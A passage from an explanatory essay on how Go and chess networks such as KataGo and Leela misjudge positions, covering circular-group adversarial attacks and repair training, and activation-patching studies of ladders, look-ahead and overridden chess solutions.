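Wang and colleagues note that KataGo uses a hard-coded routine to count liberties and gives the counts to its network as part of the input. KataGo has this routine because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that an opponent could capture a very large group. The network therefore does not need to pass partial totals around a ring to find the literal number of liberties, so the example above cannot fully describe its mistake.

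The explanation could still hold in a different form. Leela Zero receives only recent stone positions and whose turn it is, so it has to compute liberties itself, and it also misjudges circular groups. KataGo's network may also compute fighting liberties, which a literal count does not provide, and it could make the same error with those.

A third possibility is that the network miscounts eyes. One reason to study eyes first, as Wu advised, is that overcounting them has a more predictable effect than overcounting liberties. Suppose a ring has one eye, and the network counts it again on the second lap, so that the ring appears to have two. In training, groups with two eyes are almost always safe whatever surrounds them, so the value head is likely to predict with near certainty that the ring will survive. The effect of overcounting liberties depends on the rest of the fight. If all the enemy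 groups around the ring have two eyes, for instance, extra liberties only delay its capture. Wu reported that his own tests showed the same kind of misjudgement with eyes.

The two versions make different predictions about a ring with no eyes. An error in counting eyes should leave its evaluation unchanged, because counting zero eyes several times still gives zero. An error in counting liberties should still make the ring look too safe. Researchers could build such a ring around a living enemy group, so that the space inside could not serve as an eye.

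### Positions that differ by one or two stones

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circle itself causes the misjudgement. They took positions with a circular group and broke the circle with the smallest possible change, keeping the game state as similar as they could. They also made a control pair in which the circle was already broken.

| Position | Change | Status of KataGo's group |
|---|---|---|
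| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead in both |
| From a person's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead in both |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive in both |
| Control, from the same game | The latest move goes to a different point | Ring broken in both |

In the first three pairs, the change did not affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best move was. The score stayed the same in the first and third pairs and changed by at most one point in the second, too little to affect who was winning. Yet many versions of KataGo, run without search, gave very different evaluations of the two positions in each of the first two pairs.

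These versions fail the invariance test. The group is dead whether or not the stones form a ring, so we know which evaluation is wrong. The consistency checks in chess did not show which of two conflicting evaluations was wrong.

Wu edited positions in much the same way and got matching results. KataGo's errors disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the enemy group inside it remained surrounded. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside. The errors therefore do not come simply from trouble with surrounded groups or with liberties inside a ring.

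Together, these edits are strong evidence that the network uses a shortcut. Its evaluation depends on whether a group closes into a loop, even in positions where this does not affect the correct result. Neither the group's size nor the general strangeness of the position can easily explain this, because changing the colour of a single stone hardly alters either. Wang and colleagues made only a few pairs, from positions where they expected the effect, but Wu describes the same pattern across many positions.

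The edits do not identify which function the network computes. A running total of liberties, a repeated count of eyes, or a crude rule that large enclosing groups are safe would each produce these results. The network could have learned the crude rule because groups that surround enemy stones usually win the fight.

Testing rings of different sizes could help separate these explanations. In a network with a fixed number of layers, a running total would complete fewer laps of a longer ring, so the overcount should shrink if the number of liberties stayed the same. There is no reason to expect this if the network uses the crude rule. Another test would keep the ring intact and add real liberties one at a time until the ring should win the race. An evaluation based on the running total should change too early, while one based on the crude rule might not change at all.

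### Activations in layer 26

Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo on both positions in each of these pairs and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The version they studied has 40 blocks of layers, and each layer they examined has 256 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each point on the board.

For the second pair in the table, the activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair and, less clearly, in the pair where the ring was alive. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where a similar change had no effect on a ring. The control matters because changing any stone will alter some activations.

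A second comparison kept the position fixed and changed the network. After the KataGo project began training on circular groups, the same channels at layer 26 changed in much the same way as when Wang and colleagues broke the ring. The extra training therefore seems to have affected part of the computation that responds to rings.

The channels may only reflect a mistake that the network made in an earlier layer. Across a series of KataGo versions, the effect of the extra training was small in the early layers and became pronounced from about layer 21, so Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause. A channel that changes over the whole board also does not look much like a liberty count for one group. It could instead represent something broader, such as which side is ahead. The pair with the living ring is some evidence against that, because the same side was winning in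 both positions and the channels still differed.

The value head may not use the activations that differ between the two positions. To test this, researchers could copy the activations of the two or three channels from the network's run on the broken ring into its run on the intact one. If the evaluation then became roughly correct, the network's error would depend on those channels. If it barely changed, the differences in those channels would probably be a by-product.

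Even a successful result would not prove that the running total is the mechanism. Researchers would also need to find partial counts in earlier layers, show that these counts grow as they travel around a ring, and show that altering them changes the evaluation.

### Training on circular groups

In mid-December 2022, Wu configured KataGo to start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. He chose many of the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The ring stays in place across these examples, which resemble the pairs in a sensitivity test.

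By May 2023, the original adversary was winning only 5.9% of 2,000 games against the latest large KataGo network without search, and none of 400 games with search. Wu reported that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically within two months, and took this speed as further evidence that ordinary self-play had contained very few such positions.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing power as in its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured circular groups, but it now tended to build them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 56%.

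If the repaired network had learned to count each liberty or eye only once, moving the ring should not have helped the adversary. The network seems to have learned to handle the kinds of circular group it was shown, or to have added a partial correction to its old method, either of which would be enough to defeat a fixed opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks, which had received more than twice as much of this training. By then, online players had contributed further examples, and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from prepared positions. The table combines this paper's results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked.

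| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 47 |
| May 2023 | Circular group | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | Circular group | 65,536 | 27 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong circular group | 65,536 | 56 |

These rates show that a new adversary could still find circular groups that the latest network misjudged. Because each adversary had a different amount of training, we cannot tell from the rates whether KataGo was becoming more or less robust. People could also carry out these attacks by hand.

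In another experiment, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games played against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

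All nine adversaries used circular groups. They varied the size and location of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly affects how difficult the positions are for people. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the final KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The repeated training therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searched more, but didn't remove the weakness.

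Wu thinks the variety of circular groups is part of the problem. A ring can have a large eye, a small one or none, the group inside can be alive or dead, and each group in the fight can have a different number of liberties. Ordinary self-play covers the corresponding fights between non-circular groups, but the networks do not seem to apply enough of what they learn from those fights to rings. An adversary needs only one combination that the training missed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover these combinations, since KataGo learns to resist any fixed attack with fairly little compute.

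### The gift attack

The one attack in the table that does not use a circular group exploits the *superko* rule. Most versions of Go have this rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, and KataGo then needs to take one back. The rule forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This attack works less well when KataGo uses more visits, since the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

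Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he switched between versions of the superko rule. The network therefore fails a sensitivity test, because the rule determines whether the gift is harmless or disastrous. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised from ordinary games, where similar shapes appear fairly often but the choice of superko rule almost never matters.

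Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo's input marks moves that the superko rule forbids. But the recapture becomes illegal only after KataGo has given up its two stones, so to avoid the mistake the network would have to predict how the rule will apply. A network given a fact about the current position may not work out what follows from it, which may also be why KataGo misjudged circular groups even though its input included information about liberties.

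### A Go player without convolutions

Wu's explanation depends partly on convolutions. In a vision transformer, *attention* layers let the network relate each part of the board directly to every other part, not just to neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go player with a 16-layer vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. It learned from self-play, without any games by convolutional programs.

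They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the strongest professionals. According to a page on the project's website, *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after making mistakes in a complicated opening that has also troubled other Go programs.

The transformer was also vulnerable to circular groups. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a circular group. The transformer misjudged such groups even on 11-by-11 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

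Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness, and suspect self-play training or deep learning more generally. Their result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions. It does not rule out the running total as the cause, because a transformer could also learn to add up counts without recording which stones it has included. The other half of Wu's argument, that large rings are too rare for training to correct the mistake, applies to any kind of network. Before this experiment, Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The two kinds of network could also fail for different reasons, and win rates alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

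A 2025 study suggests that the type of network still makes some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. Both had ten blocks and learned from the same million games between strong human players. The mean squared error in recognising circular patterns was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. On 24 of the adversary's games, what they call the attack probability was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one.

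These results also make it less likely that self-play alone causes the vulnerability, since both networks learned from human games and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large circular groups are rare in both human games and self-play, so their rarity remains a plausible common factor. The mixed network's improvement is weaker evidence that it learned a correct concept, because the 24 games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and KataGo learned to resist that adversary but then lost to a retrained one.

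### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since these attacks. Its training website lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, the first trained mostly on the project's public games. In August 2026, the project released a transformer-based network design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. None of these announcements gives results against circular groups, and the most recent network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

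Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 is no substitute for such a test. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. A Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), describes the deciding game as mainly a contest for territory without fierce fighting. Pelrine, by contrast, had used circular groups to beat an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

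The newer networks probably handle many circular groups better than the 2022 version did, because KataGo's self-play has included prepared examples since December 2022. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built learned only from its own games, so its results make it hard to predict how the new transformer, trained with those examples, would perform. A fair test would train a new adversary against the current network, then check the network's raw evaluations on rings of sizes and shapes missing from the prepared positions.

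## Ladders and look-ahead: intervening on the activations

Researchers can test whether a network's output depends on particular activations, such as the channels that respond to rings in KataGo, by changing those activations while the network runs. They have done this for ladders in Go and for moves several turns ahead in chess.

### How patching and ablation work

Activation patching starts with two positions that are nearly identical but should produce different outputs, such as two Go boards that differ by one stone. In the standard procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher

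1. runs the network on one position, the source, and saves its activations;
2. runs it on the other position, the destination, but overwrites a chosen set of activations, such as one channel in one layer, with the saved ones;
3. lets the remaining layers finish the computation;
4. compares the result with the network's normal outputs for the two positions.

If m is a number taken from the output, such as the value or the log probability of a particular move, then

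share recovered = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination).

A share of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and a share of 1 means it made the output equal to the source's. For example, if the value is +0.6 for the source, −0.4 for the destination and +0.4 after the patch, the share is 0.8/1.0, or 80%.

A patch can change the output only if later layers use the patched activations. A large share recovered is therefore evidence that the output depends on the patched information, which no probe score can establish.

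Ablation sets activations to zero or to their average over many positions. It is cruder than patching because a channel may carry several facts about the board, and zeroing it destroys all of them. A patch between two boards that differ by one stone changes only what depends on that stone. Patches also tend to keep activations closer to those the network normally produces.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose a network rates a group as safe only if it detects both of the group's eyes, and it marks each eye in a different channel. If both eyes are missing from a board, copying in one eye's channel from the intact board doesn't change the rating, because the other eye is still missing. But copying either eye's channel from the eyeless board into the intact one makes the network rate the group as dead. The first patch tests whether the copied activations are sufficient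 to restore the output, and the second tests whether the activations it replaces are necessary for it.

A network may also hold the same information in two places, so removing one copy has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on language models in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss when another component failed. An important component can therefore look minor in an ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that results can also change with the choice of m and how researchers construct the second input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that copied activations may not fit their new context, and recommends patching unrelated activations as a control.

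### Ladders in Leela Zero

In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender extends it by one stone, and the attacker puts it in atari again from the other side. As this repeats, the stones form a diagonal staircase across the board. If nothing is in the way, the defender runs out of room at the edge and loses the group. If the ladder runs into another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, the group gains liberties and escapes. A single distant stone can determine whether a large group is captured, so a correct evaluation has to take it into account.

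Beginners learn to read ladders quickly, but they are hard for Go networks. AlphaGo, KataGo and other systems use separate code to work out ladders and supply the results to the network as input. Leela Zero's network does not receive this input. In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used patching to investigate how that network evaluates ladders without search.

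Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each with the beginning of a ladder and Black, the attacker, to move. One board in each pair also had a white stone in the ladder's path, which acts as a ladder breaker. The measure m was the policy head's log probability for the move that continues the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. On these boards, the breaker made the policy head less likely to continue the ladder, as it should.

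Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and copied in activations from the boards with one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers recovered 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel recovered 15.7%. On a typical board without a breaker, the patch would lower the log probability of continuing the ladder to about −2.88, so the probability would fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch replaces only 1,805 numbers in a network with 40 layers of 256 channels.

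The channel responds to the breaker about as early as it can. Information in this network travels at most two points per layer, so in one of Du's examples the breaker needed at least four layers to affect the ladder move. By then the channel already differed sharply between the two boards. It is less clear how the earlier computation produces this difference. Du traced it to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but these accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

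### What the ladder channel represents

Du also moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy head's output changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same, so the channel does not detect ladders. It may register little more than a white stone on a certain diagonal, and other parts of the network may use that information to evaluate a ladder when there is one.

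On Du's boards, that simple fact always agrees with the required concept, because the ladder fails exactly when there is a white stone in its path. In real positions, the two can differ. For example, if a black stone stands on the path ahead of the breaker, the chase usually ends there and the attacker wins. Researchers could add such a stone to the 50 boards with breakers. A network that computes who wins the ladder should then rate the move highly again, but one that only detects white stones should not.

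The network's method doesn't seem to be general. Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. Du attributes this to players almost never playing ladders out, which makes long ones very rare in the training games. The network may also miss distant breakers, because five layers can gather information from only about ten points away. It would have to detect breakers farther away in some other way.

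Ladders can run in four diagonal directions, and Du studied only those from upper right to lower left. The network does about equally well in all four but has a separate mechanism for each. Preliminary work by two of Du's collaborators found a similar early channel for each of the other directions. A convolutional network isn't built to treat rotated boards as equivalent, so it has to learn every direction from examples.

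Four separate detectors can together produce a correct judgement, so their presence is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. But because they are separate, the network could handle an unusual breaker correctly in one direction and wrongly in another. Rotating each test board, as Fluri and colleagues did in chess, would expose such differences.

These results also concern only the policy head. The value head draws on the same shared layers, so it probably uses the channel too, but Du did not measure how the patch changed the value. In a whole game, that change would depend on how much the ladder was worth.

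### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In chess, a move may be good only because of a later move it makes possible. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network uses information about such later moves when it runs without search. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. A network might choose the knight move because it resembles sacrifices in its training games, or because it uses information about the rook's later move to h4.

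The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have only one winning first move, and kept a puzzle if

- a much smaller network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, so the solution was not obvious;
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

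About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

For each puzzle they needed a second position to patch from. They made small random changes, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece, and looked for one that spoiled the winning move by Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the output of a smaller, weaker network. This focused the test on whatever Leela detects and the weaker network doesn't. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)).

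In the early layers, the square they had altered mattered most. In the last layers, it was the square where the first move lands, which the policy head reads directly. In between, the square where the third move lands had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from these three squares, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

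### An attention head that carries information back

In a transformer, *attention heads* move information between squares. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which sets how much information one square receives from the other. Jenner and colleagues patched each head's output in turn, and one head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

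Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from its landing square. If a rook was moving to h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except the one the rook came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect, which makes it unlikely that the drop came from general damage to the network.

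They also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given where the first move lands. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. The patches and ablations show that the network's choice also depends on information at the third move's landing square.

Jenner and colleagues, unlike Du, repeated their interventions with the value head, measuring the log odds of winning. The results were broadly the same, and the attention head in layer 12 mattered about as much as it did for the choice of move. So in these puzzles the value estimate also depends on information about a move two turns away.

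The effect depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, and there zeroing the single weight in layer 12 had less effect than zeroing the rest of that head's weights. The head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices and have some other role in other positions.

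### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe could detect that square only slightly better than in an untrained network.

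The effect tended to be strong if the opponent had just captured on the square where the player last moved and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weaker if the three moves landed on three different squares, and weakest if the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied. The same order held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The head in layer 12 followed a similar pattern, with some exceptions. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head mattered more in other lines.

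The pattern recurs at different depths, which suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms instead of learning each depth separately. But the pattern also depends on captures and checkmates, which is harder to reconcile with a general look-ahead procedure, because such a procedure should work wherever the pieces land. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

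Probes found the landing squares of the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's own. The network may use the information indirectly or not at all.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares two lines. Out of about 4 million puzzles, some 600 met the conditions, including that the network give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disrupting the activations at the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if each line's prospects affect the choice, but the effects were small and the four groups of puzzles contained only 36 to 111 each.

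### Tracing a missed checkmate

Patching whole squares or heads does not reveal which facts they carry. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those facts in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which studies a newer Leela network called BT4. They trained a simpler substitute for each part of every layer. Each substitute had to reproduce the original's output using 16,384 *features*, only 30 of which could be active on any square. Many features matched simple descriptions, such as "an enemy knight stands here". The substitutes are approximate, and the worst explains a little over 60% of the variation in the original's output.

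To measure a feature's importance, Lin and colleagues subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the network. For two competing moves, they compared the 100 features that mattered most to each. On average the two sets overlapped by 7%, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. They also traced the knight sacrifice on g6 and found that features for the rook's attack from h4 contributed to the choice of that move, which is consistent with the earlier evidence of look-ahead.

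The most detailed example is a position the network gets wrong. White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. A black rook would defend h7 if a black knight were not in the way. BT4 gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Such failures are rare, since the network solved 99.6% of 20,000 sampled mate-in-one puzzles.

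The network represented the facts that make the move checkmate. Three features carried information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square. Cutting the connection from d3 in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, though that pushes the activations past zero into a range the network may never produce. In another test, Lin and colleagues copied a feature for the black rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn. The probability fell to 9.3%, a change in the direction expected when a square gains a defender.

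The mistake depended on a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate:

| Move | Original position (%) | Pawn removed from the board (%) | Feature for the pawn removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a failure of invariance in the policy head. Checkmate ends the game, so it is the best move with or without the pawn. The edited board is enough to show this failure. Removing the feature adds less evidence than it might seem to, because a feature that marks White's own pawns is nearly part of the input.

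Lin and colleagues attribute the error to an excessive concern with defence. They found that removing the pawn feature weakened another feature, related to exchanging queens, by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of the checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 points when they removed the pawn feature. Their explanation may be partly right, but the queen-exchange feature accounts for little of the error.

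### The dispute over learned search

A critic of Jenner and colleagues argued that the network could have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, a pattern might include a rook's ability to reach h4 later, so information about h4 would affect the first move without anything like a search. Unfamiliar positions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a general search procedure should still work there and a stored pattern might not.

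The critic therefore tested the network on composed chess problems, which specialists design to be surprising. The critic started with 193,704 problems and removed those with altered rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move. This left 1,895, and White could force a win in all of them. The policy head chose the right first move in slightly more than half, but the value head rarely rated these positions as won. The average winning probability was about 40% for the checkmate problems that the network solved and about 30% for those it did not. Longer mates were no harder for the network than short ones. When White was far behind in material, the average probability fell almost to zero, even for solved problems.

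That last result is especially relevant to a value function. Material predicts the winner in most games, but a forced checkmate decides the game regardless of material. If the evaluation stays near zero when one side has a forced checkmate, it is following material, which only correlates with winning.

One of the paper's authors replied that the composed problems were probably too hard for the network, which may often have chosen the right move because it looked natural. The original study excluded most such cases by using only puzzles that a smaller, weaker network failed to solve. The author predicted that the same interventions would have weaker effects on the composed problems, and agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic worried that this filter selects puzzles for being hard for networks of this kind, but accepted that the results fit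 a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

The two sets of results are compatible. The interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about later moves in the forcing puzzles it solves. The composed problems show that it cannot reliably recognise forced wins in general. The length of the mates is weaker evidence against look-ahead, because composers may give short problems more surprising first moves. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, Lin and colleagues found that BT4's accuracy did fall with length, from 99.6% for mate in one to 70.7% for mate in five. That could reflect a limit on look-ahead, but long patterns are also rarer in training.

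### Interventions and the positions tested

A patch can also have a large effect without being specific to the concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives an example involving pins against the king in the 270-million-parameter chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. A linear probe on the network's activations detected pins much better than probes on the raw board or an untrained network did. Shifting the activations in the direction that separates pinned from unpinned pieces changed the network's value output. These results alone would suggest that the network both encodes and uses the concept.

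The study then tested a different direction, for positions where a bishop, rook or queen simply stands in line with the king. A shift along this direction changed the value more than a shift of the same size along the pin direction, although the two directions were almost unrelated. The shift along the pin direction also rarely changed the network's recommended move. Alignment is an obvious candidate for a shortcut, since every pin requires it but many aligned pieces pin nothing. A related concept that might explain the same result is a better control than a random direction, which would have been too easy a test.

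The result of even a perfectly specific patch applies only to the kinds of positions tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise. If a shortcut matches the required concept in every test position, as it could on Du's boards, patching a layer that encodes only the shortcut could recover 100% of the effect.

A larger sample would not necessarily help. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because they needed to know which later moves to look for. This filter would have removed any puzzle where a shortcut led Leela to the wrong move.

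Patching tests need to include positions the network misjudges, such as intact rings of stones for KataGo. In chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends the look-ahead tests to puzzles where Leela's network finds the solution internally but outputs a different move.

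## Correct chess solutions computed and then overridden

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only on puzzles that Leela's network solves. When the network outputs a wrong move, it may never have computed the right one, or it may have computed it and then ranked another move higher. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read the network layer by layer to distinguish these cases. Later versions of the paper, titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, add experiments on the cause.

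### Reading a layer through the policy head

The policy head normally receives the activations of the last of Leela's 15 layers. Each layer updates a running set of activations, 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It adds the output of an attention step and then that of a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. After each addition, the network normalises the result to a standard scale. If h is the set of activations, one layer computes

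h′ = norm(αh + attention(h)), then h″ = norm(αh′ + feedforward(h′)),

where α is a constant of about 2.34.

To find which move the policy head would favour after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero. Those layers then only rescale what they receive, and the unchanged policy head converts the result into move probabilities. This technique, the *logit lens*, comes from research on language models. Unlike a probe, it has no weights to fit, so it cannot learn the solution itself. Some variants train a small translator for each layer to match the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements between earlier layers and the final output that matter here.

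The policy head was trained to use only the last layer, so its readouts from earlier layers could be meaningless. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues had the readouts play a tournament against one another. With layers numbered from 0, the ratings were 351 for the input, 1117 for layer 11, 1356 for layer 12, 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The intermediate readouts therefore contain real information about which moves are good, but they rank the moves very differently from the final output. The correlation between the two rankings is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12.

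A puzzle is *forgotten* if the correct first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the output. The ranking changes so much from layer to layer that a correct move can rank first at some layers by luck.

### A checkmate that disappears from the output

In the paper's main example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. By Stockfish's evaluation, every other move leaves Black worse off by more than four pawns. The table shows the probability (%) of several moves at different depths.

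| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes h4 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
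| Rook to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

The winning move, one of four queen captures, is already the most probable move at layer 0, but the four captures together have 98% of the probability, so this readout shows little more than a bias towards captures. By layer 12, the winning capture has reached 88.3% and the three losing ones have dropped to about 6% in total, so the network must have distinguished it from similar-looking moves. At layer 14, three quiet retreats that all lose have 75% of the probability.

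Most forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. The first move of the solution is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move. In one such puzzle, a rook sacrifice that wins the enemy queen has 82.7% probability at layer 10, but the final output ranks a quiet king move higher. In another puzzle, the network replaces a queen sacrifice that leads to mate with a capture on a7, which gains material but loses the game.

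### Tests for look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12 carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. They filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as the earlier study had, but also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%, as a sign that it could follow the winning line once that line had begun. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar selection gave 23,601 solved ones for comparison.

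For 7,460 of the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found a suitable altered position to patch from. They excluded puzzles where an altered square was also a landing square in the solution, or where a later move landed on the same square as the first, which left 5,597. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the remaining puzzles, whereas a square with no special role would pass about 5% of the time.

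They then zeroed the one attention weight in layer 12 that links the two landing squares. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mate-in-two puzzle, it lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The output therefore still depends on the information about the later move, but not enough for the network to choose the correct move. Two of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead gave similar results, and the other two had no visible effect.

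These effects concern the probability that remains in the output. To test whether the intermediate solution also depends on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues cut the same weight and read the policy at layer 13. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at that layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles when they cut the weight, and in 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. When they also cut the corresponding weight in a layer 13 head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matched control.

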